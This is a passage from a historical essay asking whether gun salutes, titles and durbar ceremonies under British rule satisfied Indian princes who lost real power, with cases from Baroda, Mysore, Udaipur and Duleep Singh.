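Curzon had the same problem in 1903. Millions had died in the famines of 1897 and 1900, and tens of thousands of people were still in relief camps. The economist and former civil servant R. C. Dutt thought an expensive durbar was a dubious "gift" to such a country. The *Hindoo Patriot* called it "an extravagant waste", and the *Bengalee* asked what Curzon had done to revive Indian industries. Even the *Statesman*, a British-run newspaper that had first praised his art exhibition, later called it "a glorified bazaar". Congress held its annual meeting early so that its own exhibition, at Ahmedabad, would open before Curzon's. The Gaekwar of Baroda spoke there in very simple clothes, and a few weeks later he wore his jewels at the Delhi durbar.

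In his 1902 essay "Atyukti" ("Exaggeration"), the poet Rabindranath Tagore called the coming durbar a deceitful kind of overstatement. He also attacked the rich Indians who flattered their rulers with gifts. He wrote that if Indians preferred begging at their masters' door to improving their own lives, famine and disease might as well finish them off.

Curzon defended his plans for the 1903 durbar before his Legislative Council in September 1902. He said that every Indian ruler had marked his accession with a durbar, and that the custom was familiar and even sacred. He conceded that a change of monarch made little difference to millions of people in remote places, but he thought the whole community benefited from a visible bond with its sovereign. He also insisted on keeping costs down. The amphitheatre's white and gold domes had bamboo frames that cost about a shilling each, and its pillars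 were borrowed railway rails covered in plaster.

Curzon did save money, and the durbar's £299,000 cost was less than two years' rent for Berar. But the argument that the durbar followed Indian custom was weaker than it sounded, because an Indian ruler attended his own accession durbar and the Emperor was in England in 1903.

### Who the ceremonies were for

Codell thinks the first two durbars were meant to win over the princes and the educated professional classes, and that by 1911 the British also wanted the loyalty of the Indian public. The invitations and announcements broadly support this. Montagu told the Commons in 1911 that the government wanted to make the ceremonies as popular as possible. Lytton does not seem to have been concerned with this in 1877.

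The British also aimed to impress people outside India. The title of Empress was partly an answer to the Tsar. Curzon gave journalists good vantage points and an elaborate system for sending their reports home. *Looking Back at a Visual Archive* (Sundaram, 2012) quotes him writing afterwards that India's "scattered and often warring atoms" had become a single whole. The official history made a similar claim. *The Great Lesson of the Durbar* (Wheeler), a newspaper extract from that history, states that the durbar "showed to the world" that India's millions had achieved lasting unity under the British Crown.

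Ordinary Indians often had a poor view of the ceremonies. Europeans watched Curzon's procession from the fort, while Indians stood in the streets behind a line of soldiers. They could, however, see the army. In 1911 the King reviewed 50,000 British and Indian troops in a parade four miles long. Neetha Rani argues that the military reviews at all three durbars reminded Indians that British rule rested on force, and that Britain would use it against any threat to that rule. The princes saw the same parades, so their good behaviour at Delhi is poor evidence of what the banners and medals had achieved.

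Still, some of the popular enthusiasm of 1911 seems to have been genuine. The King and Queen appeared on a balcony of the fort, as Shah Jahan had once done at his window, and about 100,000 people passed below. When the King and Queen left their thrones in the arena, many Indians spontaneously rushed forward to kiss the thrones and the ground where the couple had stood. The King could evidently inspire reverence in a crowd, though a year later somebody tried to assassinate Hardinge during his own ceremonial entry into Delhi.

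To audiences in Britain and abroad, photographs of a hundred rulers bowing to one throne made it look as if the princes had accepted British supremacy. The British therefore needed the princes to attend and bow properly, which gave each prince a little power over the ceremony. He could damage it by staying away, as the Maharana of Udaipur did in 1903, or by bowing carelessly, as the Gaekwar of Baroda was accused of doing in 1911.

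## How rank was withheld and what it did not protect

A prince who stayed away from a durbar risked punishment. In 1870 the Maharaja of Jodhpur missed one at Ajmer because he would not "sit on an equality" with the Maharana of Udaipur. The Viceroy, Lord Mayo, called his absence "a deliberate and premeditated insult" to the Queen's representative. Keen reports that cutting the Maharaja's gun salute seemed too mild a punishment, and that Mayo could suggest only one other penalty, taking away his Star of India. The British had few penalties between reducing a salute and deposing a ruler.

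The British could impose small penalties easily and reverse them later. Cutting Tonk's gun salute in 1867 required no troops, and they could restore the guns to a successor who behaved better. They could also delay a ceremony, which was a more serious threat when the ceremony gave a ruler his powers.

In 1886 the young Holkar of Indore was waiting for the British to install him. He had promised to send away his male lover, Gopalia, but on the day of his private inauguration he granted Gopalia an estate in full durbar, and the chief official of the state tied a pearl necklace round Gopalia's neck. No British officer was there, so the Agent to the Governor-General pretended not to know. But officials proposed to postpone Holkar's full powers unless he kept Gopalia away from the public installation. The installation went ahead, apparently without Gopalia. The threat had protected the ceremony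 but had little effect on Holkar's private life. Three years later Gopalia turned up on a ship, supposedly on his way to Europe with Holkar.

### The fall of Malhar Rao

Baroda was one of the three highest-ranking states, so its history is a good test of how far rank protected a ruler. In 1873, the British decided to reduce Baroda's salute. That same year, they set up a commission to investigate the government of its Gaekwar, Malhar Rao, who begged them not to humiliate him in this way.

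In *Gold cannons and a poison plot*, the historian Pillai (2019) writes that the commission examined ninety-two complaints and thought some exaggerated, but accepted many of the worst charges after hearing two hundred witnesses. It confirmed the abduction of "respectable married and unmarried women". It also found that the government had not paid its creditors and had used force to harass bankers and other wealthy citizens.

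On the morning of 9 November 1874, Colonel Robert Phayre, the Resident whose reports had led to the inquiry, felt sick after a few sips of fruit sherbet, as Pillai recounts in *A Maharajah in court*. The British tried Malhar Rao, the Gaekwar, for poisoning him. In *Not Their Land*, Pillai treats the case as a British plot and writes that Malhar Rao's British lawyer picked it apart. The British still deposed Malhar Rao in 1875 and exiled him.

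EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, says the British hoped to tighten their grip on a very rich state. The commission's findings suggest a more respectable motive, to end misrule. Both may be true, since the misrule gave the British grounds to remove a man they wanted gone for other reasons.

Malhar Rao kept his ceremonial dignity almost to the end. The Times of India, in pages that also cover his arrest, describes the Governor-General's Agent receiving him courteously at the Residency and leading him to its durbar room in front of nearly all the officers in camp.

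The British then chose the next Gaekwar themselves. They wanted a boy young enough to train, and found Gopal Rao, a twelve-year-old who could not read. He came from a distant branch of the ruling family that farmed on a small scale in Kavlana, a village three hundred miles to the south. In May 1875 he became Maharaja Sayajirao III, and a Council of Regency governed Baroda for him. The British therefore raised Baroda's salute again in time for Lytton's assemblage, though they now controlled its government more closely than before. The salute belonged to the state and did not protect any particular ruler from being removed.

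### Permission to travel

Sayajirao's British tutor, Frederick Elliot, taught him languages, arithmetic, political economy and Indian history, and tried to make him an even-tempered gentleman. In 1881 the Viceroy gave Sayajirao full powers. Keen cites the British Agent's account of the investiture, which lists 234 European guests, some of whom danced every night. Only eight Indian gentlemen attended the state banquet.

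The training did not produce the reliable ally the British wanted. Sayajirao employed the Bengali revolutionary Aurobindo Ghose, gave money to the nationalist Bal Gangadhar Tilak, and spent long periods abroad. Segura-Garcia (2024) records in *Princely Anticolonialism from India to "Free America"* that the Government of India refused in 1894 to let him visit the United States or anywhere else, and that he could not leave India again for six years. She thinks officials worried about both absentee rulers and the Indian exiles he might meet.

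On 20 July 1900 Lord Curzon made this kind of control a written rule for every prince. His circular required rulers to apply to the Government of India well before travelling abroad. Provincial governments could no longer approve a journey in advance, and the Viceroy's Council kept an "unfettered discretion" to refuse. Curzon argued that rulers owed their subjects hard work in return for British protection. He conceded that travel might broaden an intelligent ruler's mind, but predicted that most rulers would come home with expensive furniture and bad habits.

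Pillai writes that people generally saw the circular as a rebuke to Baroda. The dates fit, since two days before it Curzon had written a scathing letter about the Gaekwar, who had complained that England received him with less distinction than the Khedive of Egypt. But Curzon was angry with other travelling princes too, and earlier that month he had refused the Raja of Pudukkottai permission to leave India. The Gaekwar thought of protesting against the circular, but his advisers talked him out of it.

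Lord Hamilton, the minister in London, agreed with Curzon that many princes were like children, but he objected to the circular because it showed the world how closely the British controlled them. The Queen and her family were apparently also upset. A Maharaja visiting Britain could be a guest of honour, and Curzon had now made it public that such a guest needed permission to make the trip.

Sayajirao retaliated in small ways. He tried to avoid Curzon's durbar of 1903, complained that the government had "forced" it on him, and then used a death in the palace as an excuse to arrive several days late. Curzon considered him the only important prince who was disloyal. Sayajirao is said to have sent him a telegram reading "Bon Voyage, may India never see the like of you again" when Curzon left India in 1905.

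By 1910 British officials worried more about the people he met than about his spending. He met Indian revolutionaries in Vancouver, Paris and London. The Government of India drew up a list of people it warned him not to meet, including Taraknath Das, who had organised a meeting to welcome him to Vancouver.

### The bow to George V

In November 1911, a month before the King's durbar, Lord Hardinge sent London a long indictment of Sayajirao, the ruler of Baroda. Police had found hundreds of copies of a banned book in Baroda, disguised as a work called *Vegetable Medicines*. Seventeen of the 167 books the government had banned came from the state. When the Bombay police raided Baroda, an official there asked who had given them permission. Hardinge also complained of Sayajirao's "pretensions to equality" and his support for Congress.

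Hardinge wanted Sayajirao to publish a condemnation of the revolutionaries, in words the government had approved, and to banish officials it did not trust. He also wanted a British officer in charge of Baroda's police. If Sayajirao threatened to abdicate, Hardinge proposed to let him.

Sayajirao therefore had good reason to look loyal when he went to Delhi. At the durbar on 12 December he was second in line, after the Nizam. Each ruler was supposed to walk up to the thrones, bow separately to the King and the Queen, take seven steps backwards and return to his place. Sayajirao made a short bow and turned round too soon, so that the King and Queen saw his back. Most other details are disputed.

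Papers Past's *The Late Durbar*, a New Zealand newspaper report from that week, repeats the *Daily Mail*'s claim that Sayajirao turned away with a smile whose meaning was "unmistakeable". Another newspaper reported that he walked up jauntily, swinging a stick. It also reported that he barely rose when Hardinge came in, then sat down again and stretched out his legs while everyone else stood. Lawson's *Delhi Durbar*, an article reposted by Bharata Bharati, draws on the diary of Lilah Wingfield, an Anglo-Irish aristocrat who was there. It describes Sayajirao "nonchalantly twirling a gold-topped walking stick". A hostile article from February 1912, also in Papers Past, called the smile "a gesture of contempt" and claimed that he had not bowed to the Queen at all.

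Sayajirao wrote to Hardinge to apologise as soon as he heard of the accusation. According to The Spectator's (1911) summary of the letter, he said he had been overcome with confusion in front of the King, the Queen and the huge crowd. He had not noticed exactly what the Nizam did and, being second, could not watch anyone else. The magazine called his apology "abject" and his bow apparently insolent, but allowed that he might only have been indiscreet. Hardinge gave the letter to *The Times*, which printed it beside a list of the Gaekwar's other offences.

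Pillai believes that Sayajirao made an honest mistake. Sayajirao had missed a rehearsal, he was upset that morning for personal reasons, and film of the durbar shows other princes paying homage in much the same way. Pillai also denies that Sayajirao swung his stick. A mistake seems the best explanation of the turn, because a deliberate insult would have been reckless when Hardinge was already looking for grounds to act.

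Stage fright does not explain Sayajirao's clothes. He came in everyday dress, without his state jewels or the sash and robes of his British honours. Still, the Nizam had worn very plain clothes to the durbar of 1903, apparently without trouble. Sayajirao may have meant to show a little independence in his dress and then shown far more by accident when he turned his back.

Some of Sayajirao's admirers also preferred to believe that he had done it on purpose. The Labour politician Keir Hardie, in an article reprinted in Otago Witness' *Coronation Durbar* (1912), praised him for keeping upright and refusing to "kiss the foot of his oppressor", and added that a man whose eyes are in front can hardly be expected to walk like a crab. Nationalist editors in India made him a hero as well. This praise did not help Sayajirao, who needed people to believe that he had made an innocent mistake.

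### From sedition to etiquette

Nuckolls (1990), in *The Durbar Incident*, explains the affair as "political displacement", in which people who cannot resolve a problem in one area of politics, or in one political language, convert it into another where they can deal with it. In his view, this made the Gaekwar's behaviour easier to interpret, which reduced confusion and allowed people to act.

The argument fits Hardinge's difficulties well. His case against Sayajirao in November rested on banned books, awkward officials and meetings abroad, for which Sayajirao always had an innocent excuse. Hardinge expected criticism if Sayajirao lost his throne on those grounds. A bad bow was a much simpler matter, because there was a rule about seven steps, thousands had seen a prince break it, and everyone knew the remedy was an apology.

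Sayajirao had to prove his political loyalty as well as apologise for his manners. The government left him out of the King's departure from Delhi, and Hardinge would not see him until he had apologised. Early in 1912 Sayajirao ordered his subjects to treat anyone who stirred up hatred of the British as an enemy. He dismissed an employee who had recently met Aurobindo, and on later journeys he accepted the Resident's lists of people to avoid. By March a newspaper in Papers Past wrote that his efforts against sedition showed he was serious about his promises of loyalty.

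The British had used the same method in reverse in 1877. When Lytton spoke of the Nizam's "loyalty" and "allegiance" at Delhi, the minister Salar Jung translated the words as "friendship" and "alliance". Lytton had the translation corrected. He then demanded an openly political document, a written acknowledgement of British supremacy, and rejected several drafts before he got it.

But Nuckolls's theory may overstate the bow's importance. Hardinge had drawn up his demands and prepared for an abdication before the durbar, so he already had ways to act. Without the bow, he might well have got similar concessions a few months later. The incident did give him a public apology and a weakened opponent at a convenient moment.

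Sayajirao recovered some favour by giving generously to the British war effort from 1914. He had changed his conduct mainly to keep his throne, and in 1919 the British made him a Knight Grand Commander of the Order of the Indian Empire. He had belonged to the senior order, the Star of India, since 1887, throughout the years when the British thought him disloyal.

### Who governed while the prince held court

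After 1881 Sayajirao largely ran Baroda himself. Keen argues that in many other states, ministers and officials took over governing while the ruler went on holding ceremonies.

This often began while the ruler was a child and British-appointed officials ran his state. Sindhia of Gwalior, himself a former child ruler, told Hardinge in 1915 that political officers had used these periods to end old abuses and improve the finances. But he thought they had also weakened the people's personal loyalty to their prince.

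Mysore had one of the highest salutes in India. When the British handed the state back to its dynasty in 1881, they left it a powerful chief minister and a staff recruited largely from British India. Keen thinks the Maharaja had little to do except sign what these officials put in front of him.

In Hyderabad, the number of officials from outside the state rose from 230 in 1886 to 447 in 1894, when there were 680 senior officials in all. The British set up a Cabinet Council, which was to meet three times a month, to stop the chief minister from becoming a despot. The Nizam could change any of its decisions, but his ministers rarely managed to see him and business piled up. The officials increasingly governed by themselves, and neither the Nizam nor the Resident really controlled them.

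As part of this change, the ceremonial durbar split from the state council, which did the governing. Keen takes the point from Edward Haynes, a historian of the Rajput states. A ruler had once needed his durbar to impress and win over kinsmen who could threaten him. After the British guaranteed his throne, he no longer had to bargain with his kinsmen like this.

Haynes sees the same change in the buildings. Early rulers held court in plain hill forts, sometimes under murals of a raja surrounded by his kinsmen. Their successors built more luxurious forts to overawe those kinsmen, and then city palaces for administration and for receiving the representatives of the Mughals or the British. Finally, rulers built luxury palaces outside the town, with room for garden parties. Haynes remarks that these palaces were better suited to their later use as hotels than to a working durbar. Keen finds this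 rather cynical, and Baroda gives good reason to agree with her. Its ruler Sayajirao, whose Lakshmi Vilas Palace cost about £180,000, was one of the most active in India.

Control of the budget also let British officials favour ceremonies that honoured their own royal family over those of the prince. In Pudukkottai, in the south, the Political Agent disputed the Raja's request for money for the Dassara festival every year from 1852 to 1884. In 1867 officials refused him Rs 10,000 for his daughter's coming-of-age rites, but three years later they allowed him Rs 20,000 to attend a reception for Queen Victoria's son.

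His minister, Sashiah Sastri, then changed the terms of the Raja's gifts of land. About 70 per cent of the state's cultivated land was free of tax, and much of it supported people who served the Raja or the temples and owed their position to his generosity. From 1888 Sastri paid the palace servants wages instead, and let them keep their land permanently if they paid tax on it. They may have been no worse off, but they now worked for something closer to a government department than a king.

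### Residents who had to bargain

Residents had limited power over the princes and did not secretly direct every state. Keen stresses that the British had too few men and too little money to run the states, and that they needed the princes' loyalty after 1857. The political officers she describes spent much of their time negotiating and trying to "muddle through". Their superiors often criticised them for interfering, and able chief ministers outmanoeuvred them. Even deposing a ruler was awkward, because the government worried about how other princes would react.

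Hyderabad again shows the limits of British control over the princes. In 1898 the Foreign Secretary of the Government of India warned that overriding the Nizam would be as big a step as the government had ever taken in an Indian state. One Resident there described himself as a lightning conductor, carrying off storms that might wreck the administration. Princes could also refuse to pay. In 1895 the Maharaja of Jodhpur held up a railway by refusing to fund it, because he would lose jurisdiction over the land it ran on, which he considered a blow to his izzat, or honour.

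The Maharaja used the language of honour to defend his right to govern a strip of his own territory, so his objection is a reason not to treat honour as the opposite of power. The hands-off policy of 1909 partly addressed the concerns of rulers like him, and under a new manual political officers were to "leave well alone" unless misrule was extreme.

### After 1947

After independence in 1947, princes whose states joined India gave up governing them but kept their titles, salutes and annual allowances, called privy purses. The Constitution of 1950 guaranteed the allowances and promised respect for the princes' privileges. In 1970 the Indian government withdrew its recognition of the princes by presidential order. The Supreme Court struck the order down, so Parliament amended the Constitution in 1971 to abolish both the recognition and the allowances. By then the princes had no states or armies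 to bargain with, and they did not have the votes in Parliament to block the amendment.

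## Whether the princes were satisfied

When the princes resisted the Indian government in 1970, they were defending an income as well as a title, so their resistance cannot show which they valued more. Most of the evidence from British India is also ambiguous. A ruler who thanked the Viceroy for an honour depended on the Viceroy to keep his throne, so he had reason to sound grateful whatever he felt.

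The princes' actions are a better guide to whether they were satisfied than their speeches at Delhi. Seeking rank and paying for it prove little by themselves, because a prince could want honours and still resent losing power. The main test is whether princes who had plenty of rank still asked for power. It also matters which they chose when the two conflicted.

### Asking for rank and paying for it

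Rulers of states of every size asked for rank. Those with small states in western India asked for gun salutes and got knighthoods, and in the late 1920s rulers sent the Indian States Committee requests for salutes and titles along with their claims to territory. They also cared how they ranked against each other. The India Forum describes Rajput rulers sneering at Marathas in the Chamber of Princes, while the Nizam was aghast at the idea of sitting as an equal with lesser rulers from either group.

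These quarrels are some of the best evidence that princes could put rank ahead of power. The Chamber let them bargain with the British together, and their disdain for one another weakened it. The Nizam may have had a practical reason for keeping his distance, since the ruler of the largest state could hope to get more by dealing with the Viceroy alone. The Rajput rulers had much smaller states, so this reason applied less to them.

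The princes' spending is harder to interpret. Much of what they spent at Delhi was close to compulsory, as their complaints suggest, and the money was not always their own. About half of the leading states had no fixed allowance for the ruler's household, so their rulers could pay for a procession of elephants with taxes that might otherwise have built a road. Choosing the procession shows that a ruler preferred it to the road, but not that he would have given up any of his own authority for it.

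Lord Lytton told London that Indians adored bunting, but even he doubted that a title and a grand assembly would satisfy the princes. In April 1876 he warned Disraeli that the great princes would go home disappointed and angry if they had to spend money on attending only to hear an announcement "unconnected with any practical advantage" to themselves.

The conduct of Tukoji Rao Holkar, the ruler of Indore, tends to support that view. In September 1876 he wrote to the Prince of Wales, rejoicing that the Queen was giving the princes new dignities. He ended the letter by hoping that Britain would go on respecting their independence under the treaties. At Delhi he complimented Lytton with the remark about India's stones and the finished house. But according to Keen, he was especially pleased by a promise to correct one of his boundaries. He then gave £800 towards famine expenses, although he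 had a reputation as the stingiest prince in India.

Holkar had been a knight of the Star of India since 1861, but the honour had not made him docile. In the 1860s he took up the causes of Mysore and Dhar, which both faced annexation. Later he gave a large sum to the East India Association, which the nationalist Dadabhai Naoroji had founded in London to argue India's case. British officials called his disloyalty "notorious" in their confidential letters. His compliment of 1877 is therefore poor evidence that he was satisfied.

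### The First World War

The First World War gave the princes a chance to show their loyalty through sacrifice. According to The India Forum, the Rajput states supplied 48,611 combatants. Patiala, a Sikh state in the Punjab, supplied 26,648, roughly one in sixty of its people. The princely states also provided 15 per cent of the Punjabis who enlisted in the British Indian army.

These large numbers leave little doubt that the rulers cooperated, but they are weaker evidence of how the rulers felt. A prince mostly risked other men's lives, and those men may have enlisted for the pay. The prince also needed Britain to win, since Britain guaranteed his throne.

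Maharana Fateh Singh of Udaipur, a state also called Mewar, ruled from 1884 to 1930 and avoided British ceremony more stubbornly than any other leading prince. Yet according to Eternal Mewar, the royal house's website, he founded a cavalry force that became the Mewar Lancers during the war. A ruler could evidently support the British army while disliking the place the British had given him.

The Maharaja of Bikaner, later the only Indian to sign the Treaty of Versailles, wanted something in return for the princes' help. Before the Imperial War Conference, he said he hoped that Britain would remember India's "just claims and aspirations" after the war. He also asked for a plain declaration that self-government within the empire was the goal of British rule, and imagined the princes working alongside the elected politicians of British India. A British official warned in 1917 that the government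 was encouraging the princes to form "a sort of trade union", which they would certainly use to put pressure on it.

In 1903 Curzon wrote to Lord Hamilton, the minister responsible for India, that he believed the princes had left the Delhi durbar proud of their position as "partners and pillars of the Empire". Ten days later, Hamilton asked him whether such a prominent part in the durbar would give them an exaggerated idea of their importance and make them harder to manage. If the princes did believe they were partners, Hamilton was right to worry, because they would expect a say in how the Empire was run.

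### Honours that lowered a ruler

An honour from the Queen also placed the recipient beneath her. According to The India Forum, the Nizam of 1861 put off his investiture in the Star of India for as long as he could, then refused to put the insignia round his neck and compared it to a slave's collar. The remark may have been embellished, but his reluctance is plausible because a minister of the Hyderabad court later translated "allegiance" as "alliance".

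When Sindhia of Gwalior heard that he would receive the Grand Cross of the Order of the Bath, he referred to the Queen by a word that originally meant the power to give binding orders. Lytton was delighted, but still made Sindhia come to Calcutta to collect the honour. He thought it would be "improper" for the Viceroy to travel to Gwalior, because that would blur Sindhia's place in the new hierarchy.

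The Maharanas of Udaipur had more to lose from such ceremonies than most rulers. Hindus across India already treated them as the first of the Rajputs, so a place in the British order of precedence could only confirm that rank or lower it. Keen writes that no Maharana had ever paid homage after other Indian rulers, except Sajjan Singh, who was a minor at the assemblage of 1877.

In 1903 Fateh Singh reached the railway station at Delhi, then turned back. The Victorian Web says he refused to attend Curzon's durbar as a vassal. It adds that the British several times considered deposing him, though not necessarily for this.

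Accounts disagree about whether he took part in the next durbar, in 1911. Keen, using official letters of that July, reports that he found the prospect of losing his position of superiority a "bitter pill" and a great loss of honour. The British solved the problem by making him "Ruling Chief in Waiting" to George V, and she says he took part in the ceremonies in this role. The Victorian Web and the royal house say he stayed away. Eternal Mewar's *The Royal Chair* describes the carved seat that stood ready for him at Delhi and says it later went to Udaipur.

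The accounts may all be largely right, even though a royal family has an interest in remembering an ancestor as proud. He could have accepted the post beside the King and still kept out of the arena when the other rulers came forward to bow. This would have suited both sides, because the British could say that he had attended the King while he could still say that he had never stood in line.

The story that Fateh Singh scorned a British order as fit only for officials is best treated as an anecdote. One Maharana did look down on the junior Order of the Indian Empire, but Fateh Singh accepted the highest class of the Star of India in 1887, and his family's website lists it among the events of his reign without any sign of contempt.

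Fateh Singh risked the government's displeasure to protect the rank he already had, which gives some support to the view that princes cared most about show. Yet he was also unusually powerful at home. Keen describes him as moving steadily towards autocracy, with little restraint from his nobles or the Government of India. In 1921, after unrest among Udaipur's peasants, the British let him keep his title but made him hand most of his powers to his son, despite his great standing among Hindus.

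### Duleep Singh

Duleep Singh, the last Maharaja of the Punjab, comes closer to a test of honour without power, because he had no state left to govern. He was ten when the East India Company annexed his kingdom in 1849. Under the terms he signed, he gave up all claim to it and surrendered the Koh-i-Noor diamond. In return he kept the title of Maharaja, and the Company promised a pension of 400,000 to 500,000 rupees a year for him, his relatives and his servants.

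Duleep Singh moved to England in 1854 and became a favourite of Queen Victoria. He bought a large estate in Suffolk, where he held shooting parties for the aristocracy, and in 1861 the Queen made him one of the first knights of the Star of India. For a long time he seemed to show that honours could make up for lost power.

By the early 1880s Duleep Singh was deep in debt and quarrelling with the British government. He argued that it had underpaid his pension and wrongly taken his family's private estates in the Punjab. When this failed, he began to challenge the annexation of the Punjab itself. In 1886 he set out for India, but the British stopped him at Aden. There he returned to the Sikh religion, which he had left as a boy, and gave up his pension. He then renounced his allegiance and went to Russia, where he got no help. In 1890 he asked the Queen to pardon him, which she did, and he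 died in Paris three years later.

Duleep Singh's case is evidence, though not conclusive evidence, against the idea that honour made up for lost power. He complained about money before he demanded a throne, and a larger income might have kept him in Suffolk. But his rank and the Queen's friendship did not stop him from reviving his claim once he had a reason to. For more than thirty years he had done nothing serious to recover the Punjab, and the British could easily have mistaken this for contentment.

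Other rulers with high honours also went on asking for territory or power.

| Ruler | Rank he had | What he still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Tukoji Rao Holkar of Indore, 1876–1877 | Star of India | A corrected boundary and respect for his treaty rights |
| Duleep Singh, 1886 | Star of India; the title of Maharaja | The Punjab |
| Sayajirao of Baroda, 1908 | 21 guns; Star of India | An end to treatment "like officers or servants in charge of districts" |
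| The Maharaja of Bikaner, during the First World War | A part in imperial conferences | A promise of self-government for India |
| Osman Ali Khan of Hyderabad, 1920s | 21 guns; "Exalted Highness" | The return of Berar |

The princes in the table are not a fair sample. Holkar and the Nizam were rich enough to make trouble, and troublesome rulers generated more paperwork than quiet ones. The raja of a tiny state who had lost no province may have been happy with a nine-gun salute. Still, the table includes some of the most highly honoured princes in India, and if rank could satisfy anyone's wish for power, it should have satisfied theirs.

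Princes seldom had to choose between rank and power because the British hardly ever offered them power. Lytton told Salisbury in 1876 that Britain needed the princes' willing allegiance but could not risk giving them "any increased political power" of their own. A prince who asked for two more guns in his salute may have done so because he thought he could get nothing else.

### A bigger court in Mysore

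Some rulers for whom British rank was not enough built up royal ritual at home, where they could act as kings before their own subjects, without openly defying the British. In *Princely India Re-imagined*, a historical anthropology of Mysore, Ikegame (2013) argues that as the Maharaja lost political and economic power, there was a "counter-balancing multiplication of kingly ritual, rites, and social duties".

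The British had put Krishnaraja Wodeyar III on the throne of Mysore in 1799, when he was five, after defeating and killing its ruler, Tipu Sultan. They charged him Rs 3.5 million a year, nearly half of all the tribute they collected from 198 states. To raise the money, his government sold the right to collect taxes to contractors, who pressed the peasants hard for money. In 1830 a revolt began in the north of the state, and he fell behind with his payments.

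In 1831 the Governor-General took over the government of Mysore. The order reached the Maharaja during Dasara, the annual festival of kingship, and he handed over the administration without complaint. He kept his title and his palace, and under the treaty he received an income of about Rs 1.3 million a year.

He used most of the money to keep acting like a king. He could no longer grant land, so he gave away money, food and jewels. Visitors to the palace went home with presents, and the city's poor received about 600 pounds of rice a day. His grants went mainly to Hindu temples, monasteries and learned Brahmins, but also to a Roman Catholic church in Mysore and an orphan asylum in Madras. Around 1851, the palace took direct control of the temple of his family's goddess on the hill above the city.

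| Palace staff | 1836 | 1868 |
|---|---|---|
| Religious servants | 118 | 231 |
| Pundits (Hindu scholars) | 105 | 464 |
| Lingayat priests | 17 | 93 |
| Physicians | 29 | 86 |
| Security guards | 1,208 | 1,494 |
| Everyone, including others not listed | 6,224 | 9,687 |

By the time he died in 1868, the palace employed nearly one person in six in Mysore city. The religious staff grew quickly, but the servants, scholars and priests in the table account for only about 16 per cent of the extra people. The court had grown in almost every way. The earlier count dates from five years after he lost the government, so it cannot show how large his court was when he still had power.

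He could not afford all this, and in the last four years of his life he ran up debts of Rs 1.2 million. He bought many jewels, and people said that even his son-in-law's cows wore gold chains. But his largest creditor was a grain merchant, who claimed Rs 240,000 for food.

Krishnaraja had ritual in abundance, but it did not make up for the loss of his state in 1831. Eight years later he began asking for the government back. He appealed to two viceroys and sent his court surgeon to London to lobby Parliament and the Queen. When he learned that Parliament would not discuss his case in its next session, he adopted a small boy as his heir without waiting for British permission.

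The Maharaja of Mysore got part of what he wanted in 1867, when Lord Cranborne, the minister responsible for India, announced that the British would not annex Mysore. The decision had little to do with the justice of the Maharaja's case. Cranborne made it to dispose of the Nizam of Hyderabad's claim to a share of Mysore if the British annexed it. In 1874 Cranborne, by then Lord Salisbury, wrote that the princes cared most about the show, although he had dealt with the Maharaja, who had a magnificent show and still wanted his government back. The British finally restored it to the Maharaja's adopted son in 1881.

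The palace also gave Krishnaraja some real power, because he decided who got jobs, food and presents in a city where thousands of families depended on him. Bowring, the British commissioner who ran the state in Krishnaraja's last years, complained that he refused all interference in the palace, "clinging with tenacity to the small amount of authority thus left to him". After Krishnaraja died, Bowring's officers cut the palace staff to 3,196 and limited the great distributions of food and gifts to three occasions a year.

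Two of the Maharaja's widows petitioned the Viceroy in January 1870. They complained that the new manager had deprived them of "all honours and comforts", and asked that no palace business go ahead without their approval. They wanted both honour and control, and did not treat one as a substitute for the other.

Ikegame gives a political reason for Krishnaraja's generosity. His dynasty had no kinship ties with the landowning castes who dominated the countryside, and the British did not let him build up an army, so gifts were one of the few ways he had left to influence people. His court therefore looks more like an attempt to keep what power he could than a consolation for the power he had lost.

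Ikegame also considers a religious explanation for the Maharaja's gifts. Anthropologists working in north India have found that some gifts carry away the sins of the giver, who must therefore accept nothing in return. A king in this tradition had a duty to keep giving because he took on the sins of his people. On this view, the Maharaja might have run up the same debts even if he had never lost his state. Ikegame admits that no evidence survives of how he or his subjects understood the gifts.

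### Rajput rulers and their kinsmen

Keen sees a similar development in other states. As princes lost their armies in the early nineteenth century, she writes, lavish giving became more important to them, until British officials began to cut it back. Travancore and Cochin, in the far south, were exceptions. They had also lost their independence, but their rulers had no tradition of great pomp. Keen cites Vikram Menon, a historian of the two states, who found that people there associated kingship with austerity and good conduct. Whether a ruler who lost power turned to spectacle therefore depended largely on what his subjects expected of a king.

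Among the Rajputs, a ruler often most needed to impress his own relations. Haynes (1990), in *Rajput Ceremonial Interactions as a Mirror of a Dying Indian State System*, describes how the British had to learn the rules of Indian politics and then rewrite them to make winning almost certain. Older rules could survive in ceremony. The small territory of Kushalgarh, for instance, lay inside the state of Banswara and was politically subordinate to it. But the ruler of Jhabua, a relative of Kushalgarh's chief, performed the sword-binding ceremony that authorised a new chief to succeed.

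Haynes also thinks that princes used display mainly to deal with their own kinsmen, rather than to please the British. He therefore disagrees with the historian Thomas Metcalf, who interpreted the architecture of later Rajput palaces as a sign that rulers were accepting British taste. If Haynes is right, a new palace is poor evidence that a ruler was satisfied with his place in the empire, since he may hardly have been thinking about the empire when he built it.

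Kinship may explain why ceremony developed differently in Mysore than in the Rajput states. Rajput rulers had less need to win over their powerful relatives in the countryside once the British guaranteed their thrones. Krishnaraja had no such network of relatives, so he needed his court even more after he lost his government. In both places, ceremony mattered most when the ruler had something to gain from the people watching.

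British observers noticed how large this audience could be. In 1899 Theodore Morison, the principal of the Muslim college at Aligarh, described women and children rushing to their doors to see a Raja ride past on his elephant. Harcourt Butler, a senior British official, wrote in 1907 that Hindus still revered a Raja who had lost his kingly powers. Morison was arguing that monarchy suited Indians at their stage of development, so he probably made the crowds sound happier than they were. But if subjects did respond this way, a prince had respect at home that did not depend on the number of guns in his salute.

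### Why obedience proves so little

The British archives probably exaggerate how much the princes wanted honours, because officials opened a file when a ruler asked for a higher gun salute, while rulers who thought the salutes were ridiculous had no reason to write. The files are also an unreliable measure of discontent, since asking for the return of a province could offend the government in a way that asking for two more guns would not.

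Refusing to take part was dangerous, as the Maharaja of Jodhpur found when he missed a durbar, and Sayajirao got into trouble just for bowing badly. So a ruler's attendance at a ceremony mainly shows that he could judge his own interests.

Nearly all the princes also kept their wealth and a good deal of authority over their subjects, which would explain any contentment at least as well as their salutes and knighthoods. The few rulers who lost their governments altogether but kept a title and a large income are the best available test. Krishnaraja of Mysore campaigned to get his state back, Duleep Singh tried to recover the Punjab, and Wajid Ali Shah of Awadh fought British officials from his new court outside Calcutta. None of the three seems to have been content without power, though three cases are too few to settle the matter.

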